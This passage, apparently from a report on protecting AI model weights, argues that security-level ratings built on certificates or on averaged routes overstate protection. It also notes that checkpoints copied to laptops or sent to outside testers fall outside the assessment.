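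An assessor who relied on certificates would have reached a very different result, and might have rated the hyperscaler's cluster SL4 because FedRAMP High is on RAND's list for that level. But FedRAMP High is only one of dozens of measures on the list, and the approval covers the hyperscaler's service, not how the laboratory lets its own researchers copy checkpoints.

Averaging would also mislead. The neocloud's two measured routes, at SL1 and SL3, average SL2, although an opportunist could get in through the dashboard. Averaging percentages can mislead in the same way. If four routes each stop 99 per cent of attempts and a fifth stops 40 per cent, the average is 87 per cent, but a thief who finds the fifth route succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

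The table also leaves out laptops and suppliers, so even the SL1 and SL2 ratings may be too high. If one of the neocloud customer's 30 researchers had copied a full checkpoint to a laptop to investigate a fault, a thief could steal it from the researcher's home without needing the two approvals or setting off the alarm. If an outside company had received a copy to test the model, the assessor would have to inspect that company too. If the company refused, the assessor could not confirm that the weights were protected at any level.
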